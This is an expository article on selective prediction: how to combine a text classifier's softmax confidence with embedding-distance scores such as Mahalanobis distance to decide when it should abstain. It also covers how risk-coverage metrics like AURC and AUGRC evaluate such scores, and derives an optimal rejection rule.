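# Combining embedding distance with model confidence to decide when a language system should abstain

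## What two signals can a language system use to decide when to abstain?

Large online platforms moderate comments with a mixture of software and people. A text classifier reads each comment and outputs the probability that it is toxic, and the platform then leaves the comment up, removes it, or puts it in a queue for a human moderator. Moderators can read only a small share of what people post, so a lot depends on which comments reach them. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated such a system with room to review between 0.1% and 20% of all comments. They tried filling the queue with the comments that had the highest toxicity scores, and then with the comments whose score lay closest to one half. Sending the near-half comments, where the classifier was least certain, gave the better overall system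 across models and review capacities. (Their simulated moderator never made a mistake, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real team.)

A classifier can decline to answer by passing a comment to a person. Letting a system abstain like this on some inputs is called *selective prediction*. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces its theory to work by Chow in 1957 and by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. Selective prediction also has uses outside moderation. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which a doctor checks the least certain of the automated diagnoses.

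Formally, take a predictor $f$ and a score $g(x)$ that is high when $f$ is likely to be wrong on the input $x$. An operator picks a *threshold* $\tau$. The system answers when $g(x) \le \tau$ and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is the average error on the inputs it answers. On $N$ test inputs, with $e_i = 1$ when the prediction on input $i$ is wrong and $0$ when it is right, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, writes them as

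$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \le \tau\}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \le \tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \le \tau\}}.$$

If a classifier answers 900 of 1,000 comments and gets 27 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.9 (a rejection rate of 0.1) and its selective risk is 3%. If the threshold $\tau$ is so strict that no input passes, the selective risk is undefined, not zero. Changing $\tau$ trades coverage against risk, and plotting the two gives the risk-coverage curve, which most comparisons of scores use.

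Only the order in which $g$ ranks the inputs matters here. Doubling the score or taking its logarithm changes the threshold an operator has to choose, but not the order in which comments go to a person. Scores with very different units can therefore be compared fairly.

### Which inputs a score has to separate

Suppose the classifier was trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors. Most of its later inputs will be *correct in-domain* inputs, which are ordinary editors' comments that resemble the training data and that it labels correctly. Some will be *in-domain errors*, which also resemble the training data but get the wrong label. A typical example is a dry remark about another editor's competence that half of readers would take as an insult. The rest will be *shifted inputs*, which come from a different distribution than the training data (the literature calls them out-of-distribution).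 One example is a news-site comment full of slang that is newer than the training data.

A system should abstain when it would make an error, but it doesn't get every shifted input (one unlike its training data) wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, on Wikipedia discussion comments and then applied it to a million comments from news sites. Its AUROC, the chance that it scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell sharply from 0.97 to 0.78. Yet its accuracy rose from about 92% to about 96%, largely because only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic. Calling every comment harmless would have been right roughly 97.5% of the time. Still, a system that abstained on every shifted input would have sent all million comments to moderators to catch errors on a few percent of them.

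Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* that text classifiers generalize well enough to make meaningful predictions on shifted inputs too. So even a perfect detector of shifted inputs would not reliably detect errors.

Two kinds of score are available at almost no cost, because a single run of the model already produces what they need: its output probabilities, and its internal representation of the text. (Ensembles of models, and repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, give further scores at several times the computation.)

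### Confidence scores

A classifier usually ends in a *softmax* layer, which takes one raw number $z_c$ per class, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The simplest score is *softmax uncertainty*, one minus the highest of these probabilities:

$$U_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x).$$

Several papers call it softmax response. The main alternative is the *entropy* of the whole distribution,

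$$U_{\text{entropy}}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

which also depends on how the remaining probability spreads over the other classes. Take a three-class problem. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give a softmax uncertainty of 0.4, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. With only two classes there is nothing left to spread, and the two scores rank all inputs identically. In practice they tend to be close even with more classes. On a ten-class image problem Gogulapati measured how well each score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones, and got an AUROC of 0.923 for both.

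A system that writes text makes one prediction per *token*, a word or piece of a word, so its confidence score has to summarize many probabilities. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the *sequence log-probability* is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Since every term is zero or negative, long outputs get low values even when each token is a safe choice. *Perplexity* corrects for this by averaging before it exponentiates:

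$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big).$$

High perplexity means low confidence. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sequence has probability 0.36 and perplexity 1.41. A thirty-token output that repeats this pattern ten times has a probability of about 0.00004 but the same perplexity, because perplexity adjusts for length. The drawback of this adjustment is that one very doubtful token, such as a wrong name, hardly changes the average of a long and otherwise fluent sentence.

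Model confidence can be a useful signal for abstaining on text, even though neural networks often assign high probability to wrong answers. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) compared about nine scores on a classifier that separates simple sentences from complex ones in several languages. Softmax uncertainty did well on nearly all of their measures, but it was less dependable when the test texts came from a new domain or a language with little data. Refusing only the 10% most uncertain inputs raised the macro F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights the classes equally, from 0.81 to 0.85.

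### Distance scores

Just before computing the logits, the network represents the text as a longer vector of hidden-layer values, called the *embedding*. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains that the logits are a linear function of the embedding, $z = W\phi(x) + b$, so a softmax score depends on only one number per class and discards the rest of the geometry. For example, BERT's standard version has 768-dimensional embeddings, but with two classes the probabilities depend only on position along a single direction. A text's embedding can move any distance in the 767 directions perpendicular to that one without changing the probabilities.

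A *distance score* makes use of those other directions. It is high where training embeddings are sparse. The best-known version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their recipe needs no retraining:

1. Run the training set through the network and average the embeddings of each class $c$ to get its centre $\mu_c$.
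2. Subtract from every training embedding the centre of its class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences together.
3. For a new input with embedding $h(x)$, compute the *Mahalanobis distance* (MD) to the nearest centre:

$$\text{MD}(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Papers on this topic usually drop the square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives differences less weight in directions where the training embeddings vary more. Lee and colleagues justify this with a model in which each class's embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes share the same covariance. In that model, squared MD is the negative log-density under the nearest class, up to constants.

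The shared covariance is a strong assumption, and two later scores relax it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed, gives every class its own covariance $\Sigma_c$ and adds up the class densities, weighted by how common each class is:

$$q(h(x)) = \sum_c p(c)\;\mathcal{N}\big(h(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big).$$

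This is a density, so a high value means a familiar input. Using it as a distance score requires flipping its sign, usually after taking the logarithm. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) introduced *Robust Density Estimation* (RDE) to catch texts that an attacker had altered word by word to fool a classifier. RDE first reduces the dimensions of the embeddings with a nonlinear form of principal component analysis. It then estimates each class's covariance from the subset of training examples that gives the tightest fit, so that a few outliers cannot inflate it.

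Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. In 768 dimensions, each matrix has 295,296 free entries, and the estimate is not invertible if the class has fewer than 768 examples. RDE's compression step helps. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the matrix and measure how close the surrounding training examples are. The *Local Outlier Factor* (LOF) compares the density of training points around the input with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a value well above 1 means the input is in a sparser region than its neighbours. Because the comparison is local, LOF allows for classes that are denser in some regions than in others.

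*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* (NUQ) also works from neighbours, but it uses their labels as well as their positions. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, estimate the probability $\eta(x)$ of a class as a weighted vote among nearby training examples, with closer examples counting for more. They then ask how far off such a vote is likely to be. For two classes and $N$ training examples their score is

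$$U_{\text{NUQ}}(x) = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau(x), \qquad \tau^2(x) = \frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)\,(1-\eta(x))}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of training embeddings around the input and $K$ is a constant (this $\tau$ is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the threshold above). A quarter of the density doubles the score. But so, more or less, does disagreement among the neighbours: at equal density, an even split of labels scores 2.3 times as high as a 95-to-5 split. NUQ is therefore less purely a distance score than MD or LOF, even though people file it with them.

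### The two scores on the same inputs

A two-dimensional example shows how either MD or softmax uncertainty can be high when the other is low. The harmless class is centred at (0, 0) and the toxic class at (6, 0). Their shared covariance has variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, so embeddings spread twice as far horizontally as vertically. The squared MD from a point $(a, b)$ is then $a^2/4 + b^2$ to the harmless centre and $(a-6)^2/4 + b^2$ to the toxic centre.

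The points (−4, 0) and (0, 4) are both a Euclidean distance of 4 from the centre of the harmless class. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4, because Mahalanobis distance rescales by the spread of the class, which is wider along the first axis than the second.

Now add a classifier. Lee and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply exactly the kind of probabilities that a softmax layer produces. If both classes are equally common, the log-odds of harmless over toxic are half the difference between the two squared distances. This gives the following scores for three comments:

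| Embedding | Squared MD to harmless | Squared MD to toxic | MD to nearest centre | Softmax uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), typical harmless comment | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| (3, 0), halfway between the classes | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4), unlike either class | 16 | 25 | 4 | 0.01 |

Softmax uncertainty ranks the halfway comment first for review by a moderator and the unfamiliar comment last, below even the typical one. MD ranks the unfamiliar comment first by a wide margin. It also ranks the halfway comment above the typical one, but the halfway comment's value of 1.5 is ordinary. Under this model, about a third of genuine harmless comments lie at least that far from their own centre, while only about three in ten thousand lie beyond 4. An MD threshold strict enough to refuse the halfway comment would also refuse about a third of the harmless class.

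### Ambiguity and missing data

The usual explanation for why the two signals do different jobs is that confidence scores track *aleatoric* uncertainty and distance scores track *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data itself. For example, people disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and more comments of the same kind would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data would reduce it. Kivlichan and colleagues give newly coined words and misspellings as examples in moderation.

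Aleatoric uncertainty is large for toxicity, and some moderation systems try to predict it directly. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a model that learns to predict how much annotators will disagree about a comment, and moderators can set the level of disagreement that triggers a review.

The standard illustration of the difference is the *two moons* dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. In their 2023 paper on hybrid scores, Vazhentsev and colleagues used 2,000 training points and plotted each score across the plane. Softmax uncertainty and entropy are high in the strip between the crescents, where the classes meet. MD and RDE distinguish the region that holds training data from the empty space around it well, but they stay low in the strip, where the classifier makes many of its mistakes. Kotelevskii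 and colleagues used the same toy data to show that softmax uncertainty is close to zero far from both crescents, where the classifier has no evidence. The hybrid score in the 2023 paper is high in both places, which is the basic reason for combining the two signals.

A two-dimensional toy example can show that both failures are possible, but not how common they are in 768 dimensions. There are also several reasons to think the scores match the sources of uncertainty only loosely.

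Softmax scores on shifted inputs are erratic, not uniformly low. Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and found that the entropy for the same shifted input varied from low to high across networks. They argue that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for such inputs, because it describes the mix of labels that would occur at a given input, and an input that never occurs in the data has no such mix. High entropy on a shifted comment may therefore be partly due to chance, though it still helps the system abstain.

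Distance scores can also fail because of what Mukhoti and colleagues call *feature collapse*. Training a network only to separate its classes doesn't force it to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. It may place a shifted input in the middle of a training class, and every distance score computed from that embedding will be low. To prevent this, they constrain the network during training, using spectral normalization and shortcut connections between layers, so that distances between embeddings roughly match distances between inputs. Even then, they found that clear and ambiguous in-domain examples have overlapping densities, so density cannot distinguish them.

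Some distance scores also pick up ambiguity, which makes the division between the two signals less clear. NUQ does so by construction. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that RDE does so because it uses a separate covariance for each class, which helps it follow the boundary between classes. They found RDE harder to improve on than MD for that reason.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects definitions that contradict one another on very simple cases. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but almost zero if it means the number of models still in play. If it means distance from the training data, the sense behind MD and its relatives, the answer depends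 on how much data lay nearby. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. If distance and confidence were that closely correlated in a text classifier, combining them would gain very little.

I don't think that last worry should carry too much weight. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) supports this view, arguing that correlation cannot distinguish a perfect pair of estimators from a badly entangled one.

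If the ambiguous inputs in a test set also tend to be unfamiliar, even perfect estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity will be correlated.

Direct measurements suggest that the two signals overlap considerably but not completely, and a hybrid score can gain only from the part that differs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained image classifiers on one set of photographs and tested whether each score could pick out images from another. Softmax entropy alone reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94, and embedding density improved on it by only 0.02 to 0.03. But a small difference in AUROC can hide a larger one at a working threshold. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues, with the threshold set to keep 95% of the familiar images, softmax confidence rejected 32% of the shifted ones and plain MD rejected 55%. Softmax did better on Gogulapati's test set, which contained only familiar images. Its uncertainty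 score ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.82 for a simple distance to the class centre. That result comes from one dataset, one training run and a cruder distance than MD, but 0.82 is still far better than the 0.5 of a random ranking.

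## How is a score for abstaining evaluated?

Suppose a classifier labels ten comments, and a score orders them from most to least confident. The classifier turns out to be wrong on the 4th, 7th and 10th. To draw the risk-coverage curve, start by answering only the most confident comment, then add the others one at a time and note the selective risk (the error rate among the answered comments) at each step:

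| Comments answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The curve jumps at each error and falls slowly in between. Its last value, 0.30, is the classifier's error rate without abstention, which is the same for every ordering. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, about 0.167, and a lower value is better.

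Two reference points help in reading that number. A perfect ordering puts the three errors in the last three places and has an AURC of about 0.065. (It can't reach zero, because the system has to answer the errors too as coverage approaches one.) A random ordering has an expected risk of 0.3 at every step, so its AURC is 0.3. The *normalised* area says how far a score gets from random towards perfect:

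$$\frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{0.3 - 0.167}{0.3 - 0.065} \approx 0.56.$$

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than abstaining at random, and a negative value is worse than random. For example, in their study of medical texts, Vazhentsev and colleagues got −0.29 for softmax uncertainty on a small dataset of picture descriptions, where the classifier had to detect the writer's anxiety.

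### Why the same curve gives different numbers

Some papers report areas in the hundreds because they add up the selective risks without dividing by the number of test inputs. The ten comments above would then have an area of 1.67, and 2,000 comments with the same average risk of 0.167 would have an area of 334. Such sums can rank scores on one test set, but comparing them across test sets of different sizes is meaningless.

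Papers also differ in smaller conventions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) approximates the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For the ten comments this gives 0.152 instead of 0.167, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the test set grows. Papers on language models often plot accuracy against the rejection rate instead. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls the area under that curve AUARC. AUARC is one minus the average risk, so it is 0.833 here, and higher is better.

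Even after dividing by the number of inputs, a low AURC may only mean that the classifier is accurate. The *excess AURC* is meant to correct for this by subtracting the area of a perfect ordering, which leaves 0.103 in the example. But the excess also depends on accuracy. On a large test set, a random ordering has an excess of about 0.25 if the classifier errs on 30% of inputs and about 0.09 if it errs on 10%. Normalising between random and perfect gives both random orderings a score of zero, which makes results easier to compare across datasets.

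Vazhentsev and colleagues also report the area under only the first half of the rejection curve, from answering everything to rejecting 50%, because hardly any application can reject more than half of its inputs. If the system above must answer at least five of the ten comments, its normalised area drops from 0.56 to about 0.33, because its three best answers no longer count as separate points on the curve. A paper that reports the half curve may therefore show a much smaller gain than one that reports the whole curve, even if the ordering is the same.

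### Does AURC give too much weight to confident errors?

The three errors in the example contribute very unequally to the AURC of 0.167. An error at place $t$ among $N$ predictions raises the selective risk at every step from $t$ onwards, by $1/t$, then $1/(t+1)$, and so on, for a total contribution of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

The error at place 4 contributes 0.110, the one at place 7 contributes 0.048, and the one at place 10 only 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this puts far too much weight on errors near the top. They trace it to the denominator of selective risk, which counts only accepted inputs. That is the right quantity for a patient who wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has already accepted. They consider it the wrong quantity to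 average over all thresholds, and replace it with the *generalised risk*, the share of all inputs that the system both answers and gets wrong. In the notation used earlier,

$$\text{GR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\le\tau\} = C(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

The area under the generalised risk as coverage grows is the AUGRC. It has a simple interpretation. Draw two inputs at random: the AUGRC is the chance that the classifier gets both wrong, or that it gets exactly one wrong and the wrong one has the higher confidence. This leads to a formula in terms of the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions:

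$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here are four ways to order ten predictions with three errors, so the accuracy is always 0.7:

| Places of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 4, 7, 10 | 0.71 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 3, 9, 10 | 0.76 | 0.174 | 0.095 |
| 2, 9, 10 | 0.71 | 0.224 | 0.105 |

Moving the errors from places 4, 7 and 10 to places 3, 9 and 10 improves the AUROC but makes the AURC slightly worse. Traub and colleagues found the same thing on real data when they compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One came with better accuracy and a better AUROC, but the other had a better AURC. This happened because four very confident errors, out of the classifier's 446, produced the peaks in roughly the first quarter of the curve. Among the images behind the confident errors,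 the researchers found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. Across six image datasets and thirteen confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

The point about labels probably matters more for text than for photographs. Where annotators disagree, some of a toxicity classifier's most confident "errors" will be sensible labels for comments that the annotators labelled badly, and AURC gives the most confident errors the most weight.

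The closest thing to a reply is *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, by Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024). They describe the criticism but keep AURC, and show that it is the ordinary error rate with each prediction weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions that are less confident. The weights average to one. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and an error more confident than 99% of predictions has a weight of 4.6. They also show that the usual estimate from a finite test set is biased, but that the bias disappears as the set grows. They aim to use AURC as a training objective, and don't argue that the weights are the right ones.

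The right weights depend on the coverage at which the system will run. AURC counts every coverage level equally, including 1%, where a single error among the most confident predictions sharply raises the measured risk. That suits an operator who wants to automate only the few safest decisions. A platform whose moderators can review at most a fifth of comments will never run near that level. Cutting the curve off at 50% rejection removes most of the problem for such a platform, because every error in the more confident half then has the same weight, about 1.39 times the average. AUGRC is the safer summary when nobody knows the operating point or when labels are noisy. If the operating point is known, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than any area.

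None of these areas distinguishes a costly error from a cheap one as long as each error counts as one. AUGRC does accept other loss functions, but Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, object that Traub and colleagues motivated and tested it only on classification. They attach a separate cost $L$ to each of 15,000 questions for language models. To set the costs, they had language models look at four questions at a time and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $L$, and an unnecessary refusal loses $C_R$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile when $p - (1-p)L \ge -C_R$, that is, when

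$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}.$$

With $C_R = 2$, a question whose wrong answer costs 10 requires a confidence of 73%, while one whose wrong answer costs 3 requires only 25%. A single confidence threshold therefore cannot be optimal for both, no matter how well the score orders answers by probability of error. In the test of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on the cost-weighted area (0.730 against 0.735) because it refused only 62% of the questions that had no proper answer, while GPT-5 refused 80%. The main comparison used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, so it gives little evidence of how well a graded score would order the answers.

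### Evaluating abstention on generated text

The quality of a summary or translation is usually a matter of degree, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) use a *quality-versus-abstention curve* in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. At an abstention rate of 20%, for example, they discard the 20% of outputs with the highest uncertainty scores and average the quality of the rest. They repeat this at every rate to plot the curve, which rises sooner when the uncertainty score is better.

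Measuring quality is the hard part. Automatic measures such as ROUGE-1 count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so they depend on the reference's style. Ren and colleagues trained their summarizer on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles run to several sentences, and a good one-sentence summary would get a low ROUGE-1 score against them, so Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, and they took the median as its quality. Human rating is expensive, and they had only 100 rated summaries from each of four datasets. For translation they used BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation between 0 and 1 and tends to agree better with human judges.

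They also drew *survival curves*, which show how many examples from each dataset remain at each abstention rate. A system may improve its average quality by dropping nearly everything from one source, and the average alone would not show this. Its operator may want to know if, say, all the forum posts are gone by the time the system has rejected a third of its inputs.

### Detecting shifted inputs is a different task

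Many papers on distance scores report how well a score detects shifted inputs, usually as an AUROC for separating a familiar dataset from an unfamiliar one. This is easy to measure because it doesn't require labels for whether the model was right. But a score that detects shifted inputs well isn't necessarily good for deciding when to abstain.

Suppose a classifier gets six of ten inputs right, and its four errors are two in-domain inputs and two shifted inputs that it was bound to get wrong. One score, ranking from most to least trusted, puts the six correct predictions first, then the shifted inputs, then the in-domain errors. This ranking is perfect for abstaining, since its AURC of 0.113 is the lowest possible for these inputs. But it is a mediocre shift detector, with an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks both in-domain errors as more suspicious than the shifted inputs. Another score puts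 the two shifted inputs last but leaves the in-domain errors in places 2 and 5, among the correct predictions. It detects shift perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but is poor for abstaining, since its AURC of 0.309 is not much better than the 0.4 expected from a random ordering.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a real case of this with image classifiers. They compared the highest softmax probability with the *energy score*, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which uses the overall size of the logits, information that softmax discards. The network had learned 200 classes of everyday images, and the shifted inputs were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The energy score detected the shifted images better, but it was no better at separating them from *correct* in-domain predictions, which is what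 matters for abstaining. Its advantage came from scoring in-domain errors closer to correct predictions, so that the in-domain scores were less spread out. This helped it detect shift but made in-domain errors harder to identify, and the energy score did worse than softmax at abstaining.

Xia and Bouganis expect this of most scores that move away from the softmax probabilities, including MD and DDU, because the network learns those probabilities in order to predict the label. Their own method, SIRC, keeps softmax as the main signal and adds a second score. Their evaluation counts every shifted input as an error, which is correct when the input belongs to none of the trained classes, such as a car shown to a pet classifier. But the toxicity classifier applied to news-site comments was usually right about its shifted inputs, and rejecting inputs it gets right improves only the AUROC for detecting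 shift.

The results of Ren and colleagues show a similar mismatch for text. One of their distance scores is the *relative Mahalanobis distance* (RMD), which is the MD to the task's training data minus the MD to a broad background corpus. Computed on the model's summaries, RMD separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958. The AUROC for perplexity was 0.424, which is below chance, because the model was on average more confident on the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles. Ren and colleagues measured how well each score tracks quality with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On BBC articles, τ with the human ratings was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for RMD. With a hundred rated summaries, 0.053 is indistinguishable from zero. RMD becomes useful when shifted articles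 are mixed in, because the model summarizes many of those badly, but no one could have predicted its failure on the familiar BBC articles from its AUROC for detecting shift.

### How far do the metrics agree?

Even metrics designed for abstaining often disagree about which score is best. Khallaf and Sharoff computed nine metrics for ten uncertainty scores on their sentence classifier, in five languages with five training runs each. They then measured Kendall's τ between pairs of metrics:

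| Pair of metrics | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised area and AUROC for errors | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Normalised area and raw area | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Normalised area and macro F1 after rejecting 5% | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The normalised area and the AUROC for errors mostly agree, as expected, because both are meant to measure how well a score orders the inputs rather than how accurate the classifier is. But in English, French and Russian, the normalised area gives almost no indication of which score helps most when the system rejects its 5% most uncertain inputs. This is a realistic rejection rate, and Khallaf and Sharoff also regard low rates as the practical ones.

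Some of the disagreement is noise. In English, macro F1 after rejecting 5% lay between 0.85 and 0.88 for all ten scores and varied by about 0.02 between training runs, so the ranking of the scores on that metric is close to arbitrary. The low agreement between the raw and normalised areas could come from pooling training runs of different accuracy, which is how the correlations were computed. For a single classifier on a single test set, normalising is a linear rescaling and can't change which score does best.

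The raw areas look mislabelled. Khallaf and Sharoff describe them as areas under a risk curve, for which lower is better, and report values between 0.81 and 0.94 in English. But the English classifier errs on roughly 11% of sentences, and at that error rate even the worst possible ordering has an average selective risk of only about 0.34. The values are more likely areas under an accuracy curve, for which higher is better, so the row that involves the raw area is the least reliable of the three.

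### Why calibration error is a poor yardstick

A score is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Khallaf and Sharoff included ECE among their nine metrics. A hybrid score that combines the ranks of MD and softmax uncertainty did very badly, with an ECE of 0.34 in Arabic, 0.39 in English and 0.38 in French. Most of the other scores they tested had an ECE between about 0.1 and 0.25.

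The reported error comes almost entirely from using ranks to compute confidence. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a weighted average of two ranks has a mean of about 0.5 whatever the weights, and so does the "confidence" computed from it. The English classifier is right about 89% of the time, and the gap between 0.89 and 0.5 is 0.39, which is exactly the reported error. The same subtraction accounts for the Arabic and French values. Even a perfect ordering would have an equally large average gap if it were expressed as ranks.

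An operator who needs probabilities can fit a curve on held-out data that converts each value of the hybrid score into an error rate. If the curve always rises, this can remove most of the calibration error while keeping the inputs in the same order, so the AURC stays the same. Conversely, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but the operator can't use its score to choose which inputs to reject. Rabanser splits the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect ordering into five sources of error, and shows that calibration alone can't fix the part that comes from ranking inputs in the wrong order.

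## What rule would an ideal system use to combine the two signals?

An ideal system would have the exact probability that each of its labels is wrong, and the exact frequency of each kind of input inside and outside the training domain. No real system has this information, but the best rule for using it takes only a few lines to derive, and practical hybrid scores are easier to judge as approximations to that rule.

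Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule from three costs. Rejecting an in-domain input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, answering a shifted input costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and answering an in-domain input wrongly costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. Everything else is free. The expected cost is then

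$$L = (1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{answer, wrong}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{answer}),$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are probabilities over in-domain and shifted inputs. The shifted share has no term of its own, so the costs have to reflect it.

A platform whose moderators can read only a fixed number of comments may prefer to limit rejections instead of setting a penalty for each one. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) attributes these approaches to two literatures, with work on "learning to reject" typically setting a penalty and work on selective prediction setting a limit on risk or coverage. Narasimhan and colleagues handle a limit by searching for the penalty that leads to the permitted number of rejections, so the same rule covers both cases.

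### Deriving the rule

The system can decide about each input separately. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of in-domain and shifted inputs at $x$. Rejecting $x$ contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the expected cost. Answering with the most probable class contributes

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\big(1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x).$$

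The system should reject when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

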